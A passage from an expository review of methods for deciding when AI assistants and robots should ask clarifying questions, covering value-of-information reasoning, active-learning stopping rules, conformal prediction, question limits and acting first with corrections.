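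In the London example, the first question is worth 12 if the user answers correctly 90% of the time. Suppose the model instead estimates that the user would be 99% likely to want the cheap flight after replying "cheap", and 95% likely to want the direct one after replying "direct". It would then value the question at about 16.6. If the question cost 15, the model would ask it, even though it should book a flight without asking.

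The problem arises in step 4, where the model states new probabilities instead of calculating them with Bayes' rule, the formula for how far a piece of evidence should move a belief. Beliefs updated by Bayes' rule average out to the original belief, but *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which language models' updated beliefs did not. Stated probabilities may be especially unreliable at the start of a conversation. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that in the early rounds of games, stated probabilities followed Bayes' rule much less closely than the model's internal beliefs did.

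Newer models should do better. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that larger and more capable models update more consistently. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) found that models generally violate Bayes' rule when they answer without reasoning first, but recent reasoning models calculated the exact probabilities in a synthetic classification task. When they could also run code, they came close even where no exact formula was available. A simpler remedy would be to have an ordinary program apply Bayes' rule to the answers predicted in step 3. The beliefs would then be consistent with each other, but still wrong if the predictions were wrong.

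Good beliefs are also not enough if the system uses the answers poorly. *CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adapted the VoI method for Qwen3-4B, a small open model. The score rose from 26.7% to 49.2% on a travel test but fell from 49.1% to 39.0% on a test called Telepathy. The paper points out that the standard calculation assumes an ideal decision maker. A system that ignores an answer gains nothing, and one that misuses it can do worse than if it had never asked. *CLEAT* therefore trains a model on the difference a question makes to the system's own results.

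### Allowing for corrections

Dong and colleagues gave the system a fixed set of things the user might want. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) instead have the model write the list, using a method called REVOIR (Rational Enquiry via Value-of-Information Reasoning). If a user asks who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, the model writes up to five interpretations of the question, such as one about the 1947 film and one about the 1994 remake. It then scores each from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the conversation so far, and the program converts the scores into weights that add up to 1.

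To value a question, the model writes the answer that a user with each of these intents would give. After each answer, it scores the intents again, drafts a reply to the original request and grades the draft against every intent. The value of asking is the weighted average of these grades minus a penalty for the exchange. REVOIR asks only if this exceeds the value of acting, which is the grade of a reply drafted now.

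If the user can correct the reply, REVOIR adds the expected benefit of a second attempt, minus a penalty for the correction, to the value of acting. It estimates the chance of a correction from its uncertainty about the user's intent, so a weight of 60% on the leading intent gives a 40% chance.

This can reverse the decision. Suppose the London assistant can put a flight on hold and show it to the user, who always answers truthfully, and that each question or correction subtracts 5 from the value of the result. Asking first is worth 100 − 5 = 95. Holding the cheap flight is worth 100 − 0.3 × 5 = 98.5, because the user has to correct the assistant only if its guess is wrong, which has a probability of 0.3. If a correction subtracts 20, perhaps because the airline charges for changes, holding the flight is worth 100 − 0.3 × 20 = 94, and the assistant should ask first.

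### Ambiguous questions

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues first tested REVOIR on CondAmbigQA, a set of 2,000 ambiguous factual questions. A language model played a user with a particular reading of the question in mind, and the same model graded the final answers from 0 to 1.

Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, scored 0.49 when it answered without asking any questions. With REVOIR, it scored 0.54 with about two questions and 0.55 with 5.6. A version that used expected information gain instead of VoI asked up to nine questions and never scored above 0.54. REVOIR did only slightly better than ReAct, a plain prompt that instructs the model to write down a thought and then ask or answer. ReAct scored 0.54 with 3.8 questions. REVOIR's lead was clearer with the larger Llama 3.1 70B and with GPT-5.4-mini.

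The researchers then let the simulated user correct wrong answers. They ran REVOIR with seven different limits on how many words the user would read and write without penalty. Its total of questions and corrections fell at six of the limits, in one case from 5.2 to 3.6, and rose slightly at the tightest, from 1.9 to 2.2. The information-gain version needed more exchanges at every limit. A version that asked until its uncertainty fell below a threshold went from 3.9 exchanges to 11.9, because it could not take into account that a correction might replace a question.

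Reasoning models may not work out for themselves when to ask. With ReAct, GPT-5.4-mini asked very few questions at any reasoning setting above "low", and its answers improved only slightly and unevenly. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found similar trends with Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5. They suggest that the models use the extra reasoning to compose a better answer rather than to consider whether they need more information. All three models are small, so larger ones may behave differently.

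Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite unexpectedly beat every method that asked questions when it answered straight away with more than minimal reasoning. It did so by listing the answers to several readings of a question at once. For the Santa question, it named the actors in four versions of the story. The grading favoured this approach because it didn't penalise length, though a reader may well prefer a short list to a question. An assistant can't do the same when booking a flight, because it has to choose one.

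### Making breakfast

The other test, ADAPT, had a simulated household robot make breakfast for people with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks served first. REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of the preferences after about two questions. A model fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied 43–44% after nearly ten questions.

The 59% figure is for people whose full preference profiles were among the examples in REVOIR's prompt. The figure was 56% for people whose profiles were not in the prompt, and about 50% when the prompt had no examples. The fine-tuned model had also trained on some of the same people, so REVOIR's lead is still impressive.

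It is less clear how much of REVOIR's lead comes from the stopping rule. An always-ask system put about 22 questions to each person but satisfied only 51–52% of the preferences. Extra answers should not lower performance, so REVOIR must have made better use of the answers it got. How it stored its beliefs mattered a great deal. The best version kept a separate probability for each of 16 possible preferences. Without examples, a version that instead compared six complete profiles asked a similar number of questions but satisfied only 33–36% of the preferences, no better than ReAct.

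REVOIR may also have stopped too early, perhaps partly because of its one-step lookahead. A model given all the preferences satisfied 65.5% of them, about seven percentage points more than REVOIR's best result. Each question lowered the score by only 0.0005, on a scale where satisfying every preference scored 1, so asking 13 more questions would have been worthwhile if they closed even a tenth of that gap.

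### Costs and users

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues accept that one-step lookahead is short-sighted but defend it as practical. On CondAmbigQA, REVOIR already generates 25 hypothetical answers per turn, one for each pairing of five questions with five intents. With the small Llama model, it used four to eight times as much text per conversation as ReAct.

Dong and colleagues say the questions and actions in their experiments are predefined, although their published prompts have the model write the candidate questions. They limit the choice to separate the decision to ask from the skill of writing good questions. REVOIR writes open questions, so its results suggest that the approach can work without a fixed list of questions.

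Neither study tested its method on live users. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues made their simulated user give unhelpful replies, such as "Just go with your best guess", 20% of the time. REVOIR still gave the best answers with both Llama models when corrections weren't available. They also asked nine people to read logged conversations as if they themselves had asked the original question. These people agreed with the simulated user in 72 of 89 cases about whether the final answer was satisfactory. But they would have accepted ten of the 18 answers that the simulated user rejected. Several of those ten looked fine but conflicted with what the user was supposed to have meant. Real users may therefore correct an assistant less often than the simulation assumes, and miss some of its mistakes.

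Both methods also need someone to set the cost of a question. Dong and colleagues call their method parameter-free because it has no threshold to tune, but it still depends on that cost and on how much each outcome is worth. They note that the rule would also work with a more realistic cost than their fixed one. A cost has a clearer meaning than a confidence threshold, though, because it can stay the same when the stakes change. In the CondAmbigQA experiments, REVOIR assigns no cost to messages within the word limits, even when a user gets five short questions in a row.

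Ignoring the burden that questions place on users can hide differences between models. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026) found that models with similar success rates could score very differently when unnecessary questions counted against them.

A single figure may not be right when several assistants work for the same person. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, describe two coding agents that ask questions at the same time, one about which time zone defines a business day for a sales report and the other about whether customers can combine a coupon with a loyalty discount. Whichever question the person answers first delays the other task. The delay a question causes therefore depends on what else is waiting, and Wang and colleagues prove that no ranking based on each agent's situation alone can always put the questions in the best order. In 864 simulated cases, a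 policy that estimated how much each pair of tasks would delay each other reduced total cost by an average of 18–31% compared with three standard rules for when to ask.

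## Stopping when confidence is high or answers change nothing

A stopping rule that weighs a question's value against the user's time requires someone to decide what that time is worth. A developer can avoid this by having the system ask until it is confident enough, or until new answers no longer change what it would do. Active learning has well-developed rules of this kind because the answers are labels, and a project can require thousands of them.

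### When successive models agree

Suppose a company uses active learning to build a spam filter, training a new model after each batch of emails that the staff label. The filter improves quickly at first and then levels off, after which further labels add little. Testing each model on a separate set of labelled emails would show when this happens, but the staff would have to label that set too, and active learning is meant to reduce labelling.

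Bloodgood and Vijay-Shanker (2009), in *A Method for Stopping Active Learning Based on Stabilizing Predictions*, avoid the extra labels by comparing each new model's predictions with the previous model's on the same 2,000 unlabeled examples, called the stop set. The comparison doesn't measure whether the predictions are right, but if they have stopped changing, the filter's performance probably has too.

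Raw agreement is a poor measure, because two models can agree a lot by luck. If each marks 80% of emails as legitimate and 20% as spam, they would agree on 68% of emails by chance (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). A statistic called kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two filters agree on 98.5% of the emails, kappa is (0.985 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.95. That is below the cutoff of 0.99 that Bloodgood and Vijay-Shanker use, so labelling continues. To reach 0.99, the filters would have to agree on about 99.7% of the emails, which allows only six disagreements in the stop set. Two models can match closely by accident, so the program averages kappa over the three most recent pairs of successive models.

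Across 11 text-classification tasks, the rule stopped after 2,152 labels on average, compared with 28,509 for labelling everything. The models' average F-measure was 81.70 out of 100 with the rule and 81.27 with all the labels. F-measure combines the share of flagged items that are correct with the share of items that should be flagged that the model does flag. Extra labels sometimes make a model slightly worse, which researchers in the field call "less is more".

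Some losses don't show in the averages. In a task of finding the names of DNA molecules in text, the rule stopped at 4,020 labels with a score of 82.40, while a more cautious rule used 10,640 and scored 84.73. Whether about two points are worth about 6,600 more labels depends on what a label costs, and the rule was meant to work without that information. Bloodgood and Vijay-Shanker accept that no single stopping point suits everyone and suggest letting users move the cutoff. On one spam dataset, lowering it from 0.99 to 0.97 reduced the labels from 326 to 224 and the score from 94.57 to 90.91.

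A rule that stopped when the model's confidence fell several times in a row did much worse. On another spam dataset, this didn't happen before the labels ran out, so the rule used all 56,000. On a set of web pages, it stopped after 184 labels with a score of 30.34, while stopping when predictions stabilised used 790 labels and gave a score of 83.12.

Bloodgood and Grothendieck (2013) proved in *Analysis of Stopping Active Learning based on Stabilizing Predictions* that if the agreement between two successive models, measured by kappa, is above a cutoff T, their F-measures on the stop set differ by at most 4(1 − T)/T on a scale from 0 to 1. At a cutoff of 0.99, that limit is about 0.04. It halves if every item that both models flag belongs in the category. For the result to hold on new data, the stop set has to be a large random sample of that data.

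The proof covers only two neighbouring models, so it doesn't rule out a series of small gains that add up to a large one, or a later batch with a kind of email that no model has yet been trained on. The rule also works less well for rare categories. If only 1% of emails are spam, chance agreement is about 98%, and a single disagreement among 2,000 emails lowers kappa to about 0.975. Bloodgood and Grothendieck advise using a larger stop set in such cases and a different method in extreme ones.

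### How much one more label can change

In *Stopping Criterion for Active Learning Based on Error Stability*, Ishibashi and Hino (2021) define the ideal stopping point as the one where expected error plus total labelling effort is lowest. They say nobody can find this point, because measuring the error takes spare labelled data and because error and labelling effort come in different units. They therefore look at how much one more label could change the expected error.

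Their method works for Bayesian models, which keep a probability distribution over their possible settings. Each new label shifts this distribution, and a quantity called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D, measures the size of the shift. It is zero if the label changes nothing. Ishibashi and Hino prove that the expected error can move by at most r times the width of its possible range. Their formula for r is equivalent to solving

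(1 + r) × ln(1 + r) − r = D

The divergence depends on the order of the two distributions, so one order limits how much the error can rise and the other limits how much it can fall. If D is 0.0048, then r is about 0.1, and an error rate, which can range from 0 to 100%, can change by at most ten percentage points. The proof doesn't assume that the examples are independent, which matters because active learning chooses each example based on the last.

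Ten points is a loose limit, and Ishibashi and Hino don't rely on its absolute size. They add the limits for a rise and a fall, divide the sum by a value from early in the labelling, and stop when this "error ratio" drops below a threshold between 0 and 1. In their derivation, the threshold is the cost of a label divided by a scaling constant. The rule therefore still depends on that cost, but the developer can set the threshold by watching how the ratio behaves instead of converting minutes into errors.

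In tests on eight datasets with four kinds of model, the error ratio had a correlation above 0.9 with the true error in all but one case. In that case, the error started to rise again as labels accumulated, which the ratio could not show because it limits only the size of a change, not its direction. For two of the model types, one threshold stopped the labelling at about the same stage on every dataset. But the threshold needed varied between models, from 0.01 to 0.3. With a neural network that read handwritten digits, the ratio levelled off near 0.2, so a threshold of 0.2 ended the labelling but thresholds of 0.15 and 0.1 never did.

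A higher threshold saves labels but raises the risk of missing an improvement. Ishibashi and Hino consider the right balance a subjective choice for the user. They also have to assume that the gains from labelling shrink gradually, because if gains come in bursts, the rule could stop the labelling between them.

The same thing happens in the airport transport example, where a shared car and two taxis are still equally good after the first traveller's answer. An assistant that stopped when an answer left its order unchanged would stop one question too early. An assistant that tracked its beliefs would at least see that the first answer had changed them.

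### Stopping at a set precision

Adaptive tests are computerised exams in which each question depends on the earlier answers. They can stop when the standard error of the score, roughly the typical distance between the estimate and the person's true ability, is small enough. In the simplest model, the chance of a correct answer depends only on the gap between the person's ability and the question's difficulty. If that chance is p, the question adds p × (1 − p) to the total information, and the standard error is 1 divided by the square root of that total.

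The best questions are therefore those the person has an even chance of answering correctly, which add 0.25 units of information each. Sixteen of them bring the standard error down to 0.5, and 64 bring it down to 0.25. Everyone's score is about equally precise, though some people answer more questions than others.

The true ability should lie within two standard errors of the estimate about 95% of the time. This assumes that the model of how people answer is right, that the test designers know how hard each question is, that one answer doesn't affect another, and that there are enough questions for the usual approximation to work. If someone tires halfway through, the 95% figure may no longer hold, even if the standard error doesn't rise.

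An assistant could estimate in the same way how much a traveller would pay to save an hour. To book a flight, though, it mainly needs to know which option the traveller would prefer. Suppose the direct flight costs £80 more and saves two hours, so it is the better choice if the traveller values an hour at more than £40. An estimate of £90 with a standard error of £15 is good enough to book the direct flight, while an estimate of £42 with a standard error of £5 leaves the choice open, although it is three times as precise.

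An exam with a pass mark can deal with this by stopping when the plausible range of scores no longer includes the mark. Similarly, the assistant could stop questioning the traveller when the plausible range no longer includes £40. But it would then question people longest when their true value is very close to £40, and they lose almost nothing if it picks the wrong flight.

A more direct approach is to stop when the system predicts the person's judgements well enough. *An incremental preference elicitation-based approach to learning potentially non-monotonic preferences* (Li, Zhang and Pedrycz, 2024) describes a program that learns how someone sorts options into ranked categories, such as firms into credit ratings. The program can stop after a fixed number of questions or when it reaches a target accuracy on the items it hasn't asked about. In an example with a fixed limit, the person rated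 12 of 20 firms and the resulting model placed 65% of the firms correctly, so a target of 80% would have required more questions.

Computing this accuracy requires the person's real answers on the remaining items, which the researchers had in their experiments but a system in use would not. If it had them, it would not need to ask. The system could hold back some of the answers it collects and test itself on those, but a precise estimate would take many questions, because getting nine out of ten held-back answers right is compatible with a true accuracy from about 56% to almost 100%.

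### Limiting the worst possible loss

A system that uses minimax regret keeps track of every set of preferences that fits the answers so far, without assigning them probabilities. For each option, it works out the maximum regret, which is the most the user could lose by getting that option instead of the best one. It recommends the option with the smallest maximum regret, and stops asking when that regret is below a limit.

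Suppose the assistant is choosing between the same two flights and knows only that an hour is worth between £20 and £70 to the user. The direct flight saves two hours for an extra £80, so it could be anywhere from £40 worse than the cheap flight to £60 better. The assistant favours the direct flight because the user could lose at most £40 by taking it, compared with £60 for the cheap one. But if the limit on possible loss is £15, the assistant can't book yet.

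The assistant asks whether the user would pay £45 for a taxi that saves an hour. If the answer is yes, an hour is worth at least £45, so the direct flight is better and the maximum regret is zero. If the answer is no, an hour is worth between £20 and £45, and the cheap flight could be worse by £10 at most. The assistant can stop in both cases, even though in the second it still doesn't know which flight is better.

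This guarantee covers every preference that fits the answers, however unlikely. It depends on the answers being true and on the system's assumptions about preferences being correct, such as the assumption that the second hour saved is worth as much as the first. Suppose a user who values an hour at £65 misreads the taxi question and says no. The assistant books the cheap flight with a calculated maximum regret of £10, but the user loses £50.

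Chajewska and colleagues' program stopped when the average loss was small, so it could disregard preferences that hardly anybody has. A system that uses minimax regret has to keep asking until it has ruled those preferences out. If it starts by allowing that a traveller might value an hour at £500, every traveller has to answer questions that matter only for the few who do. Li and colleagues cite a 2017 method by Benabbou, Perny and Viappiani that uses minimax regret to choose questions in decisions with several criteria.

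### Asking when more than one option survives

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) presents KnowNo, a planner for robots that take instructions in everyday language. Suppose someone tells a kitchen robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and there is a plastic bowl and a metal bowl on the counter. A language model writes four possible next steps, the program adds "an option not listed here", and the model gives each of the five a probability. KnowNo discards options with too low a probability. If only one is left, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks the person to choose.

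Conformal prediction, a statistical method, sets the cutoff using past cases. Suppose a developer collects 99 instructions, marks the correct option for each, and records the probability the model gave it. The developer then ranks these probabilities from highest to lowest. To keep the correct option 85% of the time, the developer uses the 85th probability as the cutoff, which might be 20%. A robot that gives the plastic bowl 55% and the metal one 35% then has to ask, because both are above the cutoff. If it gives them 85% and 10%, it can go ahead.

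If the next instruction comes from the same source as the other 99, the probability assigned to its correct option is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 100. So there is at least an 85% chance that it makes the cutoff. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) states that conformal prediction requires only that the old and new cases be interchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information.

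The model's probabilities don't have to be accurate. If they are poor, the cutoff falls, so more options pass it and the robot asks for help more often. Ren and colleagues saw this with GPT-3.5, which was biased towards the options labelled D and E. GPT-3.5 still met the 85% target for choosing the right plan, but it needed help in 86% of cases, compared with 67% for Google's PaLM 2.

Ren and colleagues used 400 past cases and made the cutoff slightly stricter so that, with 99% probability over the draw of those cases, the robot completes at least the target share of new tasks. The proof assumes that new tasks come from the same distribution as the old ones, and that the robot sees the objects correctly and can carry out its plans. It also assumes that the person always picks the right option, or halts the robot if the right option is missing.

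The last assumption did not hold in the kitchen. With a target of 85%, the robot chose the right plan 87% of the time but completed only 76% of the tasks, because it sometimes failed to carry out a good plan. Asking questions still helped, since the robot completed only 51% without them. With a simpler rule, which added up the model's own probabilities until they passed a set total, the robot chose equally good plans but asked for help in 81% of cases instead of 67%.

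For tasks with several steps, KnowNo scores each past case by the lowest probability the model gave the correct option at any step. With a target success rate of 75%, a robot arm sorting three toy food items this way chose correctly at every step in 76% of trials. It asked for help at 58% of the steps, and at least once in 92% of the trials. Under ideal conditions, KnowNo minimizes the average number of surviving options. This isn't the same as minimizing the number of questions, which Ren and colleagues suggest as future work.

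The guarantee is also an average over tasks. If four fifths of the instructions were easy, a robot could meet a target of 85% by getting 95% of the easy ones right and only 45% of the hard ones.

### Dropping KnowNo's assumptions

*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) drops the earlier assumption that the robot can execute any plan. The robot samples several movements, predicts the outcome of each and has a model judge which outcomes match the instruction, with "none of the above" as an extra option. If only one movement passes the calibrated test, the robot performs it. If several options pass, it asks what the person meant. If only "none of the above" passes, asking what the person wants would not help, so the robot asks them to step in and show it what to do, and learns from the correction. Yuan and colleagues report a 30% improvement in ambiguous situations over earlier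 methods that did not calibrate the model.

*Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions Based on Information Gain* (2026) disputes the assumption that people always answer correctly and aims to generate questions that are easier to answer. *Black-Box Reliability Certification* uses how often a model gives each answer when asked repeatedly, which helps when a developer can't see the model's probabilities. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) applies the single-option test to image classification. The system accepts the model's label if only one label remains, and otherwise passes the image to a suitable human expert.

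KnowNo asks at most one question before each step, so it doesn't have to decide when to end a series of questions. *Conformal Information Pursuit for Interactively Guiding Large Language Models* (Chan, Ge and colleagues, 2025) addresses that problem. Its system measures uncertainty by the average number of options that remain, and asks the question that should leave the fewest. Ideally it would stop when one option was left, but in practice it stops when its estimate of the remaining uncertainty falls below a threshold.

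In a guessing game with 20 animals, using the small model Llama 3.1 8B, the conformal system was right 83% of the time after about 10.6 questions when the answers could be full sentences. A version that relied on the model's own probabilities was right 65% of the time after ten. In that version, the estimated uncertainty stayed about the same throughout the game, so a threshold on it would have helped little in deciding when to stop. With yes/no answers, the conformal system was right only 37% of the time, compared with 57% for a method that planned several questions ahead.

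The guarantee is weaker for a series of questions. The right cutoff depends on which questions the system has already asked, and the game's 85 prepared questions allow more than 600,000 possible series of three. Chan and colleagues therefore calibrate over random series of each length, so the guarantee holds on average across those series, but not necessarily for the one a particular user has answered. Small calibration samples can also make the guarantee less reliable. On neurology questions from the medical test MediQ, with only 36 cases for calibration, the surviving options included the right answer less often than they should have.

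### Thresholds and stakes

The main objection to a confidence threshold is that it ignores how bad a mistake would be. With a threshold of 90%, an assistant that is 92% sure would order a coffee or buy a non-refundable ticket without asking, while one that is 88% sure would ask in both cases. KnowNo's target success rate has the same problem, because it counts putting a metal bowl in the microwave and putting a block on the wrong side of a plate as one failure each. A robot could meet a target of 85% success even if all its failures were on dangerous tasks.

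Defenders can reply that the threshold should depend on the stakes. With two options and truthful answers, asking is worthwhile if the chance of being wrong multiplied by the loss from a wrong choice exceeds the question cost. The assistant should therefore stop when its confidence reaches

1 − (question cost / loss from a wrong choice)

In the London example, asking a question loses 5 and booking the wrong flight loses 60, so the confidence threshold for booking without asking is about 92%. If the wrong flight lost only 10, the threshold would be 50%, and the assistant would never ask, because the likelier of two flights is always at least 50% likely. If it lost 600, the threshold would be just over 99%. Unreliable answers lower the threshold because there is less to gain from them. When the user is right nine times in ten, asking once and following the answer is worth 94 − 5 = 89. Booking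 straight away is also worth 89 when the assistant is about 82% confident, so that becomes the threshold.

This reply answers the objection by again taking into account the burden of asking a question. Dong and colleagues' experiments also suggest that this burden matters, since the best threshold changed with the penalty per question. But a developer may not need to measure the burden exactly. Three thresholds, for trivial, ordinary and expensive purchases, would avoid the worst mistakes, and people can understand and change them more easily than a table of utilities.

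Developers can also check a threshold against data, by looking at whether the assistant was right in about 95% of the bookings it made at 95% confidence. Conformal prediction includes this check, and a developer could calibrate dangerous tasks separately with a stricter target. A 99% guarantee needs at least 99 past dangerous cases, and a 99.9% guarantee needs at least 999. With fewer, the method has to keep every option, so the robot asks every time. Labelling the cases is manageable, since Ren and colleagues needed about an hour and a half to label 400 single-step cases, but finding enough realistic dangerous cases may be harder.

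A confidence threshold should apply to the probability that a choice is good enough, rather than the probability that it is the user's favourite. Suppose an assistant gives each of three hotels a one-in-three chance of being the user's favourite, and the user would be happy in any of them. Its confidence in each favourite is far below 90%, but it has no good reason to ask. Ren and colleagues take a similar approach in an extension for tasks with several acceptable options, such as bringing somebody a soda when both a Coke and a Sprite are on the table.

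### From thousands of labels to one person

Stabilising predictions works because it can compare the models on thousands of examples. Someone booking a flight makes only one choice. An assistant could build a substitute for the stop set, such as 50 flights the user might consider, and check whether its ranking of them still changes. But that only shows whether the answers have settled the questions the assistant thought of. If it has asked only about seats, meals and luggage, three answers in a row may not change the ranking even though the assistant still has the wrong date.

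An assistant also asks far fewer questions. In the spam experiments, the program started with at least 100 labels and added 20 or more before each comparison, so averaging over three comparisons added relatively little work. Somebody who has to answer three more questions to confirm that the first two were enough will reasonably feel that the assistant is wasting their time.

A label also usually has a right answer before anybody asks, so a second labeller can check whether an email is spam. Nobody but the person answering can check a stated wish. If the form of the question produces the preference, as in the gambling experiments that Slovic reviews, repeating the question could produce consistent answers, and a stability rule would stop there. Changing the form of the question before stopping would be a better test than repeating it.

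Answers from many users can make up for some of this. A company whose assistant books millions of flights can calibrate one cutoff on past requests and apply it to a newcomer from the first question. But the resulting success rate is an average over all users. If the assistant is right 95% of the time, the errors may fall mostly on the same people, such as wheelchair users whose needs differ from what the model predicts. The assistant may be confident and wrong on every trip they take, with little effect on the overall success rate.

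## Asking few questions, or acting first and accepting corrections

Value calculations and confidence thresholds depend on the system's own estimates, so they can't detect when the system is confidently wrong. Two simpler policies avoid most of the estimating. A developer can set a limit, such as three questions per request, or have the assistant act on its best guess and let the user correct the result.

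### A limit on the number of questions

The main argument for a limit is that nobody knows how much a question burdens the user. Bıyık and colleagues tuned their penalty for each question on simulated users, and Dong and colleagues chose theirs by hand. A limit requires only a rough judgement, for example that most people will put up with three questions and few will put up with 15. It also caps the number of unhelpful questions when a model overestimates their value. And it lets an assistant tell users what to expect by displaying "question 1 of 3", whereas an assistant that decides after every answer whether to continue can't show how many questions are left.

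Some research assistants confine their questions to the start of a task. According to OpenAI's *Deep research in ChatGPT*, the assistant may ask clarifying questions before it begins, and the user can then edit its proposed research plan. OpenAI's developer guide, *Deep research*, describes three steps: one model asks about the user's goals and constraints, a model rewrites the request and the answers as a detailed prompt, and the research model works from that prompt. Developers who call the research model directly have to build the first two steps themselves.

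One objection to a fixed number of questions is that requests differ. "Book the same flight as last month" may need no questions, while planning a family holiday may need ten. The best fixed number also changed with the penalty per question in Dong and colleagues' experiments. A developer can partly address this objection by treating the number as a maximum. *CONTRA* (2026), a method for assistants that write code, draws up a broad list of possible questions, removes the poor ones, and after each answer either picks another question or stops, without exceeding the maximum. This limits how many questions the user has to answer, but the system again needs a rule for stopping earlier.

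### Choosing the questions as a set

If an assistant can ask only a few questions, it should choose the set that is worth the most together. The formula for the value of a single question also works for a set if each combination of answers counts as one answer. For example, three yes/no questions can be treated as one question with eight possible answers.

The questions that are most useful individually often don't make the best set. Suppose asking about the budget for a flight would add 10 to the expected utility, asking whether the user would pay £80 more to fly direct would add 9, and asking about checked luggage would add 6. The answers to the budget and £80 questions give much the same information, so together those questions add only 11. The budget and luggage questions add 16. A simple way to find this pair is to start with the best single question and keep adding whichever one raises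 the total most. This method can fail when questions are useful only in combination, as in the airport transport example, where neither traveller's answer was useful alone.

An assistant can choose all its questions in advance or choose each one after hearing the last answer. *Maximizing Stochastic Monotone Submodular Functions* (2009), which studies choices with uncertain results, notes that plans fixed in advance are usually simpler to implement but may do worse than plans that adapt to each result.

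Fixing the questions in advance can be worse than choosing each one based on earlier answers, but how much worse depends on the problem. *Adaptive Submodularity* (2010) cites a result for problems in which the outcomes of the choices are independent and additional choices bring diminishing returns. In these problems, the best fixed set achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the value of the best adaptive plan. But one person's answers are rarely independent. For example, somebody who wants the cheapest fare is also more likely to accept a layover.

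The gap is much larger when each answer determines what to ask next. An assistant booking a trip may need to ask which client is paying if the trip is for work, or whether children are coming if it is a holiday. With three rounds of branching yes/no questions, an adaptive assistant asks three questions, but a form that covers every branch needs seven. *Interactive Submodular Set Cover* (2010) constructs an extreme case in which about ten questions are enough if they are chosen one at a time, but more than 1,000 are needed if they are chosen in advance. With a limit of two or three questions, the difference is usually modest, and a form can hide questions that no longer apply.

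### Learning to ask better questions

When an assistant can ask only a few questions, the quality of each one matters more. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model, Qwen3-8B, to make better use of a limited number of questions. They started with very detailed descriptions of photographs, hid between one and 15 details from each, and had a model rewrite the rest as an ordinary request for an image. Another model played the user. It saw the full description but was told to reveal only what the assistant asked about. After the questions, the assistant wrote its own description, and its reward was the share of hidden details that this description contained.

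In the main test, the assistant asked one question per hidden detail, and the simulated user answered every one. The untrained model recovered 27.7% of the details and the trained model 78.2%. When they couldn't ask questions, the untrained model recovered 14.8% and the trained model 13.6%, so training improved the model's questions but not its ability to guess the details.

The researchers trained a second version with simulated users who could lose patience at any point, thinking it might learn to ask the most valuable questions first. It didn't do better with impatient users, recovering 65.9% of the details compared with 69.1% for the version trained with patient users.

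They also let the models decide when to stop, with a maximum of two questions per hidden detail. Both trained versions got fewer answers on average than they did with a fixed number of questions, and they recovered about 7 to 13 percentage points less. However, the comparison favoured the fixed number because it matched the number of hidden details, which a real assistant would not know. The models had also been trained only with a fixed number, so they had never practised deciding when to stop.

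The researchers then tested the assistant with 76 people over 456 rounds. In each round, a participant looked at a photograph, wrote a request for an image like it, and answered up to 15 questions, stopping when they wanted. The median was three answers.

| Average per round | Untrained assistant | Trained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.9 | 2.8 |
| Words in questions and answers | 195 | 267 |
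| Time | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |
| Gain in the image's similarity to the photograph | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |

The gains in similarity were small on a scale where a perfect match scores 1, but the trained assistant's gain was nearly twice as large. Its advantage was clearest when people answered three to five questions, and it had no clear advantage when they answered none or one. People chose when to stop, so this doesn't prove that three questions is a better limit than one.

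The trained assistant's questions were about 21 words longer, and people wrote longer answers to them, so a limit on the number of questions doesn't necessarily limit how much people read and write. If a developer rewards a model for the information it gets from each question, training will favor questions that ask for more at once. The rounds here still took less time, but a limit on words or minutes would be closer to what users care about.

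People also stopped sooner with the better assistant, which the simulated users could not do because their patience didn't depend on the quality of the questions. M R and colleagues suggest that people may stop once they feel they have communicated enough. If so, a visible "go ahead now" button could serve much of the purpose of a limit while still letting people have a longer conversation if they want one. But questions were easier to answer in this experiment than they often are in practice, because participants had the photograph in front of them and could look up every answer. Many users don't know exactly what they want until they see a result.

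### Acting first

An assistant can avoid asking questions by acting on the most likely reading of a request and stating its assumptions. Asked for a report on last quarter's sales, it could use the calendar quarter, say so in the first line, and offer to switch to the financial quarter. Users who meant the calendar quarter don't have to answer a question, and the assistant doesn't sit waiting for a reply while they are away. Those who meant something else can react to a real report, which is often easier than answering an abstract question. In the sweater study by Saracay and colleagues, for example, people who could not answer a plain question often could after seeing examples.

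Acting first works best when the result is cheap to undo, mistakes are easy to see, and a draft helps users work out what they want. The first two conditions fit into a short formula. Let p be the chance that the guess is wrong and r the time it takes to read the stated assumption. If the user notices a wrong guess, undoing it takes time u. If not, the mistake eventually causes a loss L. With m as the share of wrong guesses that the user misses, the expected cost of acting first is

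r + p × [(1 − m) × u + m × L]

Suppose a question takes two minutes of the user's time and always settles the matter. Reading the assumption takes half a minute, the assumption is wrong 20% of the time, and the user notices whenever it is wrong.

| Time to undo a wrong guess | Cost of asking first | Expected cost of acting first | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 2 minutes | 0.7 minutes | Act |
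| 5 minutes | 2 minutes | 1.5 minutes | Act |
| 7.5 minutes | 2 minutes | 2 minutes | Equal |
| 20 minutes | 2 minutes | 4.5 minutes | Ask |

Asking first becomes better when a wrong guess takes more than 7.5 minutes to undo. It can also be better when undoing is quick, if the user doesn't notice the mistake. Suppose a report for the wrong quarter takes one minute to fix but wastes an hour if it reaches a meeting. Acting first is then better only if the user misses fewer than about 11% of the wrong guesses.

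### What a correction takes

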